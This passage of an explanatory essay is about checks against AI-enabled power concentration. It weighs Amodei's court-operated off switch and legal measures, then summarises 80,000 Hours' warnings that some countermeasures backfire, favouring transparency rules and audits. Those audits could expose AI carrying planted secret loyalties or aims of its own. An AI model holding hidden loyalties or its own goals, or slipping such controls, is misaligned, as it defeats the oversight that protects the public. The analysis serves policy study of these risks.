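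The off switch is the most promising of these checks, because judges could use it without the executive's help. That advantage disappears if the executive controls the hardware and can disconnect the switch. Most of the other measures depend on laws and promises, which work only while courts remain strong and companies fear them. The checks also mainly protect people inside the leading democracy, since a foreign government could not use an American court's switch to stop an attack on itself. Amodei's checks would make a democratic lead safer, but they suit a leader that still has rivals much better than one that has won.

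### Efforts that backfire

Some attempts to prevent concentration could make it more likely. 80,000 Hours warns that a measure against one potential winner may strengthen another. For example, government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of taking over and officials have a 3% chance. If new oversight halves the first and doubles the second, the total chance of a takeover rises from 7% to 8%.

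Warnings about concentration of power can also start a race, because people who hear that everyone else is trying to gain control may try to get it first. Belief in an inevitable winner encourages a race in the same way. Public discussion may also unite the people who would benefit from concentration against any limits on it.

80,000 Hours therefore recommends less hostile language and measures that are hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits. An audit that finds a secret loyalty is useful whether an executive, an official or a foreign spy planted it, and the same audit might also reveal an AI with aims of its own. A detailed public account of how a small group could take over a government is riskier, because some readers might use it as a plan.
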